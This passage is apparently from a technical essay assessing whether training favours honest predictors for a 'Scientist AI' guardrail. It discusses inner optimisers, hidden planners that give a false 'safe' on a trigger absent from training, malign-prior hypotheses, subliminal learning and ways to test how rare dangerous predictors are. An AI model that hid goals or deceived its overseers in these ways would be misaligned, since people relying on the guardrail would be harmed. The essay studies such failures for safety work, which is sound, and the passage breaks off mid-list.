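In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) actually ran the draw-and-discard procedure, which they called *guess and check*. They reported that the surviving networks did about as well on new examples as trained ones, and concluded that gradient descent was only a secondary cause of good generalisation. This view became known as the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly.

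Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, with 2,000 small image networks per method, each fitting 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, gradient descent scored 83.6 percent on new images and guess and check scored 82.8 percent. Those starting weights were unusually large, so by the time a network got every training image right, its answers were already very confident, the loss was tiny, and training almost stopped. With starting weights of a standard size, gradient descent scored 96.3 percent. Guess and check didn't improve, because rescaling a layer in these networks doesn't change which answer they give.

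Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent starting from networks found by guess and check, which improved them in almost all cases. Wider networks did better when trained but not when guessed, while extra depth hurt both methods about equally. They also stopped training early so that the trained and guessed networks had comparable losses, after rescaling the losses to make the comparison meaningful. At the same loss, the trained networks were still more accurate.

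This last result is the most relevant here because it shows enrichment inside a loss band, in this case of good networks. Nothing in the experiment suggests that training favours harmful networks, but it does rule out the simplest reason to expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be close to 1, which is that training just samples from whatever fits. The experiment is very small because guess and check quickly becomes infeasible. A coin-flipping classifier fits 16 yes/no labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in 4 billion, so nobody can run this test on a language model.

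Theory has not settled the disagreement either. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that width and depth have opposite effects on guess and check in matrix problems like the one Razin and Cohen studied. Guess and check gets worse as the network becomes wider, until it does no better than a random network chosen without using the data, in settings where gradient descent is known to work well. It improves as the network becomes deeper, until it is perfect.

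Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a positive result for fully connected networks whose weights can take any value within fixed limits. Suppose a small network, $w$ units wide and $d$ layers deep, computes the correct answers. A large network of width $W$ and depth $D$ can contain a copy of it in a huge number of ways, because most of the remaining weights hardly matter. So a random large network that fits $n$ examples is likely to behave like the small one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of new inputs it gets wrong is at most

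$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}.$$

With $w=10$, $d=3$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, the bound is 300,000 divided by $n$, or 1 percent at 30 million examples. Madhow and Wang extended the result to training data with some wrong labels. The bound gets weaker as $W$ grows, so it doesn't conflict with Alexander and colleagues' theorem about width.

For a guardrail, this bound has the same weakness as a small loss gap, because it doesn't limit which answers are wrong.

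### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* gives a formula for which solutions Bayesian learning prefers. The theory starts from the volume of weights that are nearly as good as the best. Levine (2026) explains it for mathematicians in *Math for AI safety*.

Suppose two models each have two weights, $a$ and $b$, between −1 and 1. The first has loss $a^2+b^2$, so only the point (0, 0) is optimal. The second has loss $a^2b^2$, which is zero whenever $a$ or $b$ is zero, so its optimal weights form a cross. The table shows what share of each model's possible weight settings have a loss below a given level.

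| Loss below | Share for $a^2+b^2$ | Share for $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

In general the share shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed loss gap and $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. The exponent is 1 for the first model and 1/2 for the second, though a logarithmic factor makes the second column of shares fall slightly more slowly than $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. Neural networks resemble the second model because they multiply weights together, and many weights have no effect while others are zero. For a model without this redundancy, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. For a neural network it can be far lower, which means that many weight settings have a loss close to the minimum.

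The formula for Bayesian learning follows in two steps. After $n$ examples, a solution with average loss $L$ has a likelihood of $e^{-nL}$. Weights whose average loss is higher by $1/n$ lose only a factor of $e$, so roughly all the weights within a gap of $1/n$ count towards the solution, and their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the *free energy*,

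$$F \approx nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

and the posterior favours the solution with the lowest $F$. Watanabe proved a more precise version, with further terms that grow more slowly.

Suppose a crude solution has a learning coefficient lower by 50 than an accurate one, but a loss higher by 0.0001.

| Examples $n$ | Crude solution's advantage, $50\ln n$ | Its penalty, $0.0001\,n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 691 | 100 |
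| 8 million | 795 | 800 |
| 100 million | 921 | 10,000 |

Bayesian learning favours the crude solution until there are about 8 million examples, then switches decisively. At a million examples, the odds are $e^{591}$ to 1 in favour of the crude solution.

If two solutions have equal loss, more data never brings a switch. A difference of 5 in $\lambda$ at a million examples gives odds of

$$n^{5}=(10^6)^5=10^{30}$$

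to 1, ignoring constant factors. *Patterning* (2026) accordingly describes the learning coefficient as what decides which of several equally good algorithms the posterior favours.

The earlier example of a rare false "safe" added 0.0000016 to the average loss. If the predictor that makes this error had a learning coefficient lower by 50 than the honest predictor, Bayesian learning would favor it until about 630 million examples. By then the question would have appeared in training about 630 times, adding 1.6 nats of loss each time. Simulated training data might include that many examples of a hazard the designers had thought of. If the question never appears in training, the two predictors have equal loss, and Bayesian learning favors the simpler one however long training runs. The case for safety depends on which predictor is simpler, and the formula doesn't determine that.

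The learning coefficient describes random weights, so it bears on the sparsity $R_{\text{shell}}$ more than on enrichment. If the coefficient were 5 higher for dangerous solutions than for honest ones, about one in $10^{30}$ random networks within a loss gap of a millionth would be dangerous. The safety argument needs an estimate of this kind, but nobody has one, partly because there is no trained example of a dangerous predictor on which to measure the coefficient.

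Researchers can estimate the coefficient of a network they already have. The procedure, which *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies to language models, jiggles the weights at random while pulling them back toward the trained values, and records how much the loss rises on average. If $w^*$ is the trained network and $L_n$ its loss on $n$ examples, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average } L_n - L_n(w^*)\big),$$

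where $\beta$ sets how strongly the jiggling avoids high loss. Estimating the volume around a trained network directly is a related method that belongs with the question of evidence.

Levine reports that estimated coefficients jump at particular moments in training, apparently when a network acquires a new piece of internal structure. The evidence comes mostly from fairly small networks and has had only preliminary validation. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) mentions an application to transformer language models, in which refined coefficients tracked how attention heads (the parts that move information between words) specialise during training. Researchers have also used related estimators to pick out tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a language model with a billion weights. These results describe networks after training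 and don't predict which of two equally good language models training will return.

### Where gradient descent departs from Bayesian learning

Watanabe's theorem is exact for Bayesian learning, and Levine calls extending it to gradient descent an open problem. Adding the right kind of random noise to each step of gradient descent makes it sample from the Bayesian posterior. Ordinary training is also noisy, because each step uses a small batch of data. But *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that this noise has the same effect only if it stays constant throughout training and is equally strong in every direction. In real networks, the noise depends on the weights and the data.

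Gradient descent also learns in a certain order and then stops, whereas a Bayesian posterior has no order at all. The clearest case is a network made only of multiplied matrices, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved exactly. With suitable starting weights, the network learns each pattern in the data separately. If $s$ is the full strength of a pattern and $a$ is how much of it the network has learned, then in suitable units of time

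$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a).$$

Growth is proportional to $a$, so it starts slowly and speeds up before levelling off at $s$. Starting from $a=0.001$, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at time 3.5, and a pattern of strength 0.1 at time 23. At time 10 the network has learned the strong pattern fully and only 7 percent of the weak one, yet about 99 percent of the original loss is gone, because the weak pattern contributed little of it.

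In this model a pattern is weak if its effect is small or if it rarely comes up. A rare hazard could easily have a small effect too. If training stopped at time 10, the loss would be low and nearly flat, but the network would have barely begun to learn about the hazard. A Bayesian learner with enough data would have learned both patterns, since leaving one out raises the loss on every batch that contains it.

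*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the same alternation of long plateaus and sudden drops in other networks, which seem to become more complex with each drop. Theorists have proved this for linear networks and for two-layer networks on particular data, but not for deeper networks over the full course of training.

Real training can also get stuck on one side of a barrier in the loss, as the copies of BERT did. A Bayesian learner would weigh the basins on either side by depth and volume, whereas gradient descent ends in whichever one it enters.

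### How much starting weights matter

The solution gradient descent finds may then depend on its starting weights. In the linear model with one training example, the starting weights determined everything about the solution that the example did not. Under Soudry and colleagues' theorem, this dependence disappears, but only after extremely long training. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, changing only the scale of the starting weights greatly changed accuracy on new images.

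Among the language models that Chang and colleagues tested, those that shared a pretraining run had more similar refusal behavior than those that shared only the data.

A stranger case is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told one language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained another model, the student, on those numbers, which contained no references to cats. The student sometimes showed the same obsession. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in an open model from Alibaba, and another group found it in a Google model.

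Shared starting weights would explain how such a thing is possible. Suppose the teacher and student are linear models, the student has weights $w$, and the teacher has the same weights plus a small change $\Delta$. When the student copies the teacher on an input $x$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ moves its weights by $\eta(\Delta\cdot x)\,x$. The part of this movement that points along $\Delta$ is proportional to

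$$\eta(\Delta\cdot x)^2\ge 0.$$

So copying the teacher on any input moves the student toward the teacher's change, or at least not away from it, and the student picks up some of that change's effects on other inputs. If the student had started from different weights, it could move in either direction. The same holds approximately in a real network when $\Delta$ is small. The calculation applies only by analogy to the experiment in which the teacher is told to love cats, because that changes the teacher's instructions, not its weights.

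The cause of subliminal learning is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed. Its experiments use open models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its own procedure. If the paper is right, the effect is evidence less about starting weights in general than about how a particular training method restricts the changes a network can make. That restriction would still be an inductive bias, which can't be seen in the loss.

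The bound for Scientist AI assumes that training starts from random weights. A developer might save a lot of money by starting from an existing language model instead. The relevant distribution would then be the one around that model, which already has detailed representations of people who deceive and manipulate. Sparsity estimates for random weights would no longer apply.

### The smallest version of the question

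Levine describes a problem that the theory has not yet solved. In a known experiment, an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to move right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent often ran past it. Levine reduces this to one dimension, where the rules "move right" and "go to the coin" both fit the training data perfectly as long as the coin stays at the end. The problem is to calculate the probability that a trained two-layer network follows the wrong rule when the two disagree.

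For linear models, a theorem shows that the solution gradient descent finds depends on how the input represents the coin's position, not on the starting weights. The same is true of very wide networks under certain assumptions. For ordinary networks, nobody knows which solution it finds, even when the network is two units wide.

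## Does a bias toward simplicity favour predictors without goals?

Experiments on small networks suggest that training tends to find simple solutions. If the same is true of a Scientist AI predictor, this helps only if the simplest accurate predictor has no goals of its own, so we need to compare what accurate predictors with and without goals would contain.

| Part | Predictor without a goal | Predictor with a hidden goal |
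|---|---|---|
| World model, including models of people | Needed | Needed |
| Rule for reporting what the model implies | Needed | Needed, unless a planner works it out each time |
| Planner | Only inside its models of people | Needed, perhaps borrowed from those models |
| Goal | None | Needed, perhaps short |
| Reason to answer well in training | None | Needed |

Judging by this list, a hidden goal mostly adds parts to a predictor. If each extra bit of description halves a network's prior probability, 20 extra bits make a goal-directed predictor about a million times less likely than an honest one that gives the same answers in training. This is the basic reason to hope that a bias toward simplicity favours safety.

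The extra parts may be very short, though. A world model that forecasts people well has to represent planning, so much of the planner may already be there. The length of the goal also has little effect on the total weight of goal-directed predictors. A goal that takes $g$ bits to describe lowers a predictor's weight by a factor of $2^{-g}$, but there are up to $2^g$ goals of that length, so the two effects almost cancel, as they did for simple and complex functions in random networks. Goal-directed predictors still need $h$ bits to connect the planner to the network's answers and make it answer well in training, so as a group they have about $2^{-h}$ times the weight of the honest predictor. Nobody knows what $h$ is. The ratio is about one in a trillion if $h$ is 40, and about one in 1,000 if $h$ is 10.

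A planner that knows how training works can figure out that it should report the posterior, so it might not need to store a reporting rule. If it doesn't, and that rule takes more than $h$ bits, a bias toward short descriptions favours the predictor with the goal.

### Why compression can favour an inner optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument that training can produce inner optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through options internally and ranks them by an objective that it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

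One of their examples is a maze. Suppose the path through a long maze has 10,000 left-or-right turns. Storing the path takes 10,000 bits, while a program that solves any maze might take 1,000. A training method that strongly favours short descriptions could then produce the general solver, even if training used only one maze.

They make a similar argument about effort, which they measure in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate solutions. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can tune the network's answers directly, or build a network that does $x$ bits of searching of its own on each problem, at a cost of $f(x)$. If there are $N$ kinds of problem and each needs a completely different solution, the total effort on each problem is

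$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose each bit of search takes 1,000 bits of training. With $N$ kinds of problem, adding one bit of search then gains 1 bit and loses $1{,}000/N$ bits. The loss is 10 bits with 100 kinds, so direct tuning is better, but it falls to 0.001 bits with a million kinds, so search is better. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid inner optimisers by restricting what each system does. Scientist AI's predictor, by contrast, is meant to answer questions about everything.

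The formula overstates the pressure on a predictor, because the same facts, such as a law of physics, can answer many questions about the world. The argument also does not establish what a predictor would search for. It could search for the theory that best explains the facts in a question, which would count as optimisation under the definition above. Compression is therefore a good reason to expect search inside a capable predictor, but searching for explanations does not require a preference about what happens in the world.

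### Does modelling planners turn a predictor into one?

Such a preference might come from the network's models of people. Hubinger and colleagues point out that forecasting people involves reasoning about their plans, and that a network could reuse this machinery for its own planning. Some writers on AI safety forums go further, arguing that because planning is the most general way to do well in hard domains, a strong enough predictor will become a *consequentialist*, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects.

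Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments of this kind. Cohen also co-wrote the July 2026 paper on Scientist AI. They write about imitation learners, which learn to predict what a human would do. Their own opening argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and then let it die out, so a system that did this would be a very poor imitation. That argument doesn't apply to Scientist AI, whose target is the posterior rather than human behaviour, but their replies about planners inside the network mostly do.

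Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, the planner then discovers that controlling people is the best way to achieve its goals. They answer that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and that it returns only a plan. Suppose a network forecasts an engineer who wants to build computers and can send emails. The routine returns the emails the engineer would send, but nothing sends them. The plan would take effect only if the routine's available actions were the network's own outputs, and forecasting the engineer doesn't require that. They add that people plan somewhat lazily, so a planner that would seize every available resource is of little use in forecasting them.

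$h$ mostly measures this missing connection. Yudkowsky's earlier argument, from 2008, gives a reason training might supply the connection. Good prediction requires choosing what to compute next, and something has to make those choices with accuracy as its goal. It might then find that taking over more computers would improve accuracy.

Cohen and Hutter reply that this inner chooser needs a model of what its choices do, and that the simplest adequate model covers only the computation up to the answer. Because engineers build computers to keep calculations from affecting the outside world, the chooser has never had to explain any effects beyond that computation. Even if the network already has a detailed model of the Earth, including the computer it runs on, they argue that this model contains only the choices actually made. Planning requires the effects of choices that the chooser merely considers,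 and connecting those to the model of the Earth takes extra bits.

This reply is weaker for Scientist AI, because its training includes questions about the effects of releasing an answer. The network therefore learns to connect its possible outputs to events in the world, though not to choose answers based on those events. This connection is much of the extra structure that Cohen and Hutter expect a bias toward simplicity to exclude.

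### Could a simple goal fit the data?

The AI researcher David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve X optimally" is often simpler to describe than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator might therefore explain some human actions as optimal, then pursue X with inhuman thoroughness. Cohen and Hutter answer that a network has to fit its whole dataset. A model in which people act like perfect optimisers in a few contexts and like people everywhere else is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. Even very careful human work is also very different from taking over the world to guarantee the result.

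Another argument comes from a short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, in which a system comes to believe that its text is the origin story of a superintelligence and continues it accordingly. Cohen and Hutter think a network would reach this belief only if someone prompted it to, since humans wrote the data. They add that a human author can't write a plan that would work in reality, so a faithful continuation wouldn't contain one.

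Scientist AI avoids both problems more directly, by estimating whether statements are true instead of continuing text. The worry is more serious for ordinary language models. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat such models as predictors of whatever process produced their data, and warn that the models may predict the output of a hostile AI. They still consider prediction the easiest known objective to train into a model without it acquiring a different one, because prediction is so simple.

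Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest that a language model might be, among other things, an agent that minimises its prediction error or an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run. On a fixed dataset, where no answer affects a later question, the two would score the same. After release, the long-run agent would have a reason to give a worse answer now if this made the world easier to predict later. The paper assumes that a pure predictor makes each answer as accurate as possible without regard to later ones. A bias toward simplicity would favour that goal only slightly, because the dangerous goal differs by a few words and is about as short.

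### Would a hidden planner survive training?

Cohen and Hutter also respond to the argument that a network might become a schemer. They note that the 2019 paper illustrates scheming with reinforcement learning, where training rewards results, so they adapt the argument to imitators and object to it at two points.

The planner would have to believe that it lives in a program on Earth, that its answers affect how training changes it, and that later answers will affect the world. Cohen and Hutter argue that accurate prediction doesn't require any of these beliefs. A planner could instead treat each calculation as its whole world, which ends when it outputs the answer. The planner would also need a view of what counts as "itself", which no observation can settle. These beliefs are therefore extra structure that a simple predictor would lack.

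They also argue that training would gradually remove the planner. Some component of the network has to work out the correct answer, and the planner's only useful job during training is to approve it. That takes no planning, so training should replace the planner with a constant "yes" or put its weights to better use. If the planner shares weights with the component that makes the predictions, they expect its planning ability to fade, just as a network loses its ability to recognise music after training only on images. They don't consider this argument conclusive because it depends on the architecture.

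The argument from simplicity is stronger against a planner that has yet to form than against one that already exists. If the planner's approval is already as strong as it can be, small changes to its weights have little effect on the loss, so gradient descent barely updates them. Removing the planner would then depend on something other than the loss, such as a penalty on large weights.

Training could remove an imperfect planner more easily. If the planner mistakes one training question in 1,000 for a real one and gives a false "safe" that adds 1.6 nats of loss on that question, the average loss rises by 0.0016. That is about 1,000 times as much as the rare error considered earlier adds, and training would push against it. A planner that waited for a sign absent from all training questions would add nothing to the loss.

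### Hostile hypotheses inside the prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that a prior favouring short programs might itself give a lot of weight to hostile hypotheses. The posterior would then be unsafe, and reaching the unique optimum wouldn't help.

The *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior, gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of about $2^{-n}$, however long it takes to run. Scientist AI's prior over theories uses a similar rule. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that a lawful universe in which goal-directed beings appear needs only a very short program, plus a rule for which part of that universe to read out as data. In Christiano's scenario, such beings realise that someone elsewhere may be making predictions with programs like the one that generates their universe. They make their universe's output match what that person has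 observed so far, then insert a false prediction when it matters most.

The true hypothesis has to describe our laws of physics and then the place where somebody collected the data. Christiano thought that specifying the place takes enough bits to leave room for a shorter hypothesis involving hostile beings. Cohen and Hutter reply that this hypothesis needs those bits too, since the beings have to pick Earth, and this dataset, out of all the worlds worth exploiting. A hypothesis without the beings, in which the data come from a randomly chosen exploitable world that happens to be Earth, makes the same predictions and should be shorter.

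Christiano defended the idea in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a 2021 post by Cohen. He argued that the beings don't need to know how their universe is read, because they could write their message in star-sized clumps of matter, in extremely energetic collisions and in front of countless cameras. Readout rules that pick up one of these signals might together be far more probable than the rule that picks out one particular camera on Earth.

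Cohen gave an example of how little the beings could know. A small machine with 10 internal states and three binary tapes has 80 situations in which it might write output, with three options in each, so there are

$$3^{80}\approx 10^{38}$$

possible readout rules. All of them are consistent with everything the beings can observe. Cohen concluded that Christiano would have to show that evolving a whole civilisation is a shorter way to specify the right distribution of messages than writing the distribution down. This seems to be the crux, and nobody has calculated either length.

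*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that any practical predictor would favour fast programs, and that simulating a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is a very slow way to predict one dataset. A commenter answered that a hostile hypothesis only has to be more efficient than the algorithm that contains it, and that physical theories can also be slow to run. No neural network could simulate a universe in full, so the speed objection is convincing for the trained predictor. But it doesn't apply to the posterior itself if the prior counts only program length.

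Bengio and colleagues expect the mechanisms behind a difficult harm to occupy a small part of the space of theories. However, the weight their prior gives those theories depends on how short they are as well as how few. They also argue that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent, and that if an explanation involving such an agent dominated, questions about the predictor's explanations would reveal it. A posterior that gave substantial probability to a malicious agent would also give a higher probability to harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

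That last point works for a malicious agent in our world, such as a criminal whose plans the predictor infers, but not for Christiano's beings, who attack by predicting that a dangerous answer is safe. Suppose the true hypothesis puts the chance of harm after a release at 50 percent, the hostile one puts it at 1 percent, and both fit the data equally well. If the hostile hypothesis is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the true one's weight and the estimate stays at 50 percent. If it is 10 bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight and the estimate falls to about 1 percent.

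### Honest answers or human answers?

A predictor can also go wrong without any goal, by reporting what people would say instead of what is true. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a 2021 post by Hubinger based on work with Christiano, compares a model that does this with one that answers honestly. The two models have the same world model and draw the same conclusions from it. The honest model translates the question into its internal language, finds the answer and translates it back. The other model treats the question as a string of characters and looks up what a human would reply. If people answered every training question correctly, both models have zero loss.

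A rule that looks up a human's reply can rely on the model of the human to understand the question, so it is probably shorter when described from scratch. The honest rule needs a full translation between the internal language and English. The world model may already contain some of this translation, because a world model that includes people has to include how they use language.

Hubinger thought this reuse could well close the gap, but described two cases where it wouldn't. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, the meanings of words aren't available in a usable form. If it represents their reasoning more directly, it will include their mistakes, and copying their use of language would copy those too.

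Suppose the honest translation takes 10,000 bits to specify and the rule that imitates people takes 500. If the network can reuse 9,400 bits of the translation from its world model, the translation needs only 600 more, and the prior favours imitation by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, to 1. If the network can reuse 9,600 bits, about 2 percent more, the translation needs only 400, and the prior favours honesty by the same odds.

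Christiano proposed recovering the bits used on the translation by having the program specify only that honest answers and predicted human answers must agree, instead of describing the human in full. Hubinger found several ways to cheat this requirement. In one version of the proposal, the answers have to agree only on questions that the human understands, so a model of a human who understands nothing meets the condition automatically. Hubinger considered this problem basically fatal to that version.

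The Scientist AI dataset gives honesty a more direct advantage, because it records what people said separately from what instruments measured. If people would give a claim a 10 percent chance, but the honest predictor gives it 90 percent and a measurement shows that it is true, the imitator loses about 2.2 nats more on that record. If the imitator had a 100-bit advantage in the prior, or about 69 nats, 32 such independent records would cancel it.

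In this design, the network also estimates whether each claim is true when explaining why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to favour facts as explanations because one fact can account for many people's statements. They describe this as a premise that needs empirical support.

A mixed rule could still fit all the data by following measurements where they exist and human opinion elsewhere. It would be only slightly more complex than pure imitation. If no instrument had recorded a hazard and most experts dismissed it, the mixed predictor would rate the danger as small, even if its own world model implied otherwise. The predictor would have no hidden goal, but a guardrail that relied on it would fail in exactly the cases where it needed to be more accurate than human opinion.

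### Which kind of simplicity?

The comparisons so far mostly measure description length, which favours any predictor that can reuse what it already has. Counting computation changes the result. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a penalty on running time would favour stored rules over search, and conjectured that the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can't be an inner optimiser. The penalty would also disfavour the imitator if simulating a person's reply takes more steps than reading the answer from the world model.

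A network with a fixed number of layers does about the same amount of computation for every answer, so training penalises planning only indirectly, because layers used for planning are unavailable for prediction. The Explainer loosens this limit, since writing a chain of statements gives the system more steps on each question. In the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to favour inner optimisers for a similar reason, so it helps that the Scientist AI predictor keeps no memory between questions.

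Gradient descent's bias toward a solution probably depends more on the volume of weights that produce it than on its description length or number of computational steps, neither of which gradient descent measures directly. Volume and description length can favour different solutions, because a short algorithm may need precisely tuned weights while a loose set of rules of thumb may tolerate large changes. An idle planner reduces the volume if it constrains weights that could otherwise take any value, but not if the world model needs those weights anyway. Nobody knows whether a hidden goal would raise or lower the learning coefficient.

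The order in which a network learns things also matters. Training improves a network in small steps, so Hubinger and colleagues asked whether an inner optimiser is *reachable*, meaning that training can arrive at it through nearly continuous improvement. Much of a planner may have to be in place before it helps, which would make it harder to reach than its description length suggests.

Imitating people has no such obstacle. Records of what people said will far outnumber measurements in the dataset, and networks tend to learn strong patterns first. A network may therefore learn to give human answers early, then correct only those that the data contradict. Even if the honest rule is simpler at the end of training, it may not replace imitation.

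Consequence-invariant training removes one pressure toward goals but barely changes how predictors with and without goals compare in simplicity. An inner process that chooses what to compute next can still lower the loss, because its effects stay inside the network.

The formal symmetry spreads the weight over many goals without reducing the total. It therefore offers little protection against a system that tries to escape human control, because staying in operation and gaining resources would help with almost any goal.

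## What evidence could support an inductive-bias claim?

A bias toward simplicity could favour a predictor with a hidden goal or one without, depending on quantities that nobody has measured. Anyone who says that training favours honest predictors therefore needs evidence about what training produces, and a claim precise enough to test. One such claim would be that if we train this architecture on this dataset in this way and stop at this loss, at most one run in a million will produce a predictor that more than doubles the odds of this harm, and that the same will be true of the larger model we deploy.

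### What the claim has to specify

A claim that one run in a million produces a dangerous predictor must specify which runs it counts. It could count all runs that differ only in their random seed, but developers also restart failed runs, choose between saved versions and train several candidates. If a developer trains five predictors and releases the one that looks best, the chance that it is dangerous can be up to five times the chance for a single run. Copies adapted from one pretrained model also aren't fully independent, because they share whatever that model learned.

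The claim also needs a definition of danger that researchers can test. Bengio and colleagues define danger using the posterior, which nobody can compute, so an experiment has to use a proxy, such as "the guardrail passes more than 1 percent of these harmful chatbot turns". The proxy will be wrong in some cases. If it misses some dangerous predictors, finding many predictors that meet it can still refute the claim, but finding none doesn't support the claim. To support the claim, the proxy must include every dangerous predictor, even if it also flags harmless ones. Such a proxy is hard to define because it has to cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

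How unlikely a dangerous predictor must be depends on the stakes. Suppose the chance of harm is one in a million if the system stays silent, and the designers accept a doubling of the odds. Predictors that meet this limit bring the chance to at most about two in a million. A dangerous predictor might cause the harm almost every time, so if one run in 1,000 produces one, the overall chance could be about one in 1,000. The limit on the other predictors would matter much only if around one run in a million produced a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues point out that a stricter limit doesn't necessarily lower the calculated risk, because more predictors then count as dangerous and $R_{\text{shell}}$ may rise.

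The claim must also hold at the loss where training stops, and under changes in architecture, data and scale. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how fragile such findings can be. It studies emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour beyond the subject of the training. At first, a few good examples seemed to reverse the effect almost at once. Much of this turned out to depend on the length of the responses in the training data, which a safety claim about that data would probably not have mentioned. When the lengths were made similar while preserving the content, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

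### Sampling trained predictors

The most direct test is to train many predictors and count the dangerous ones. This measures the probability that the theorem bounds, without estimating $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$.

Suppose a share $p$ of training runs produce a dangerous predictor. The chance of seeing none in $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

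$$(1-p)^N=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

| Runs with no dangerous predictor | Upper limit on the dangerous share |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

*PolyPythias* increased the number of available training runs in its family of small language models to ten at each of five sizes. Even if a perfect test found none of the ten largest models dangerous, that result would still be compatible with up to 26 percent of such runs producing dangerous models. Clean results from all 50 runs would lower this limit to 5.8 percent, but only if the dangerous share is the same at every size.

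The test will probably miss some dangerous predictors. If it catches only a tenth of them, 300 clean results limit the share of predictors that are dangerous and that the test would catch to 1 percent, so the total dangerous share could be as high as 10 percent. In general, the upper limit on the total dangerous share is $3/(Nd)$, where $N$ is the number of clean results and $d$ is the detection rate.

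Refuting a claim that dangerous predictors are very rare takes far fewer training runs than supporting it. If one in a million runs produced a dangerous predictor, the chance of finding at least one in 300 runs would be 0.03 percent, so a single clear case would be strong evidence against the claim. Finding none in 300 runs would barely support it.

Researchers could try to get more from 300 runs by giving every predictor a danger score, fitting a curve to the scores and extrapolating to the threshold. If the threshold is six standard deviations above the average and the scores follow a normal distribution, about one run in a billion crosses it. If they follow a distribution with slightly heavier tails (Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom), about 3 in 100,000 do. A sample of 300 might well be too small to distinguish these curves, although the two estimates differ by a factor of 27,000.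 The extrapolation also assumes that rare disasters are extreme versions of ordinary errors, which wouldn't be true of a predictor that behaves perfectly until it sees some trigger.

### Searching within a loss band

Bengio and colleagues propose a test in Remark 5.29. Researchers would draw random starting networks to see how their losses are distributed, and train independent networks to see which loss bands training reaches. They would then search those bands for dangerous predictors by red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or adversarial search. Finding many in a narrow band would falsify a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. Bengio and colleagues say such probes can't certify that it is small, which would need either a structural argument or calibrated sampling from the bands.

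Finding dangerous predictors would not by itself refute the claim, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the share of the loss band they occupy. Goldstein and colleagues trained image classifiers that fitted their training data almost perfectly but failed on new examples, so bad networks do exist at low loss. Their existence doesn't tell us whether they make up a tenth of that loss band or one part in $10^{1{,}000}$, and a determined search could find thousands of dangerous predictors in either case. To refute the claim, the researchers would also have to show that the search found them about as often as random sampling from the band would.

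Random sampling from a low-loss band is very hard. A randomly initialized network almost never falls in one, and sampling trained networks gives the share of each kind of predictor after training, not before it. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods statistical physicists use to count a system's states at each energy level, even when states at some levels are extremely rare. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) applied such methods to small neural networks.

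Each weight in their networks could only be +1 or −1, so the smallest network, with 75,958 weights, had about $10^{22{,}866}$ possible settings. They wanted to know how many of these settings gave each combination of training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. They called this number $g(A,Q)$ and estimated it with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which starts by assuming that every combination is equally common and then repeats four steps:

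1. Flip a few weights at random, usually between 3 and 9.
2. Measure the new network's accuracy on the training and test images.
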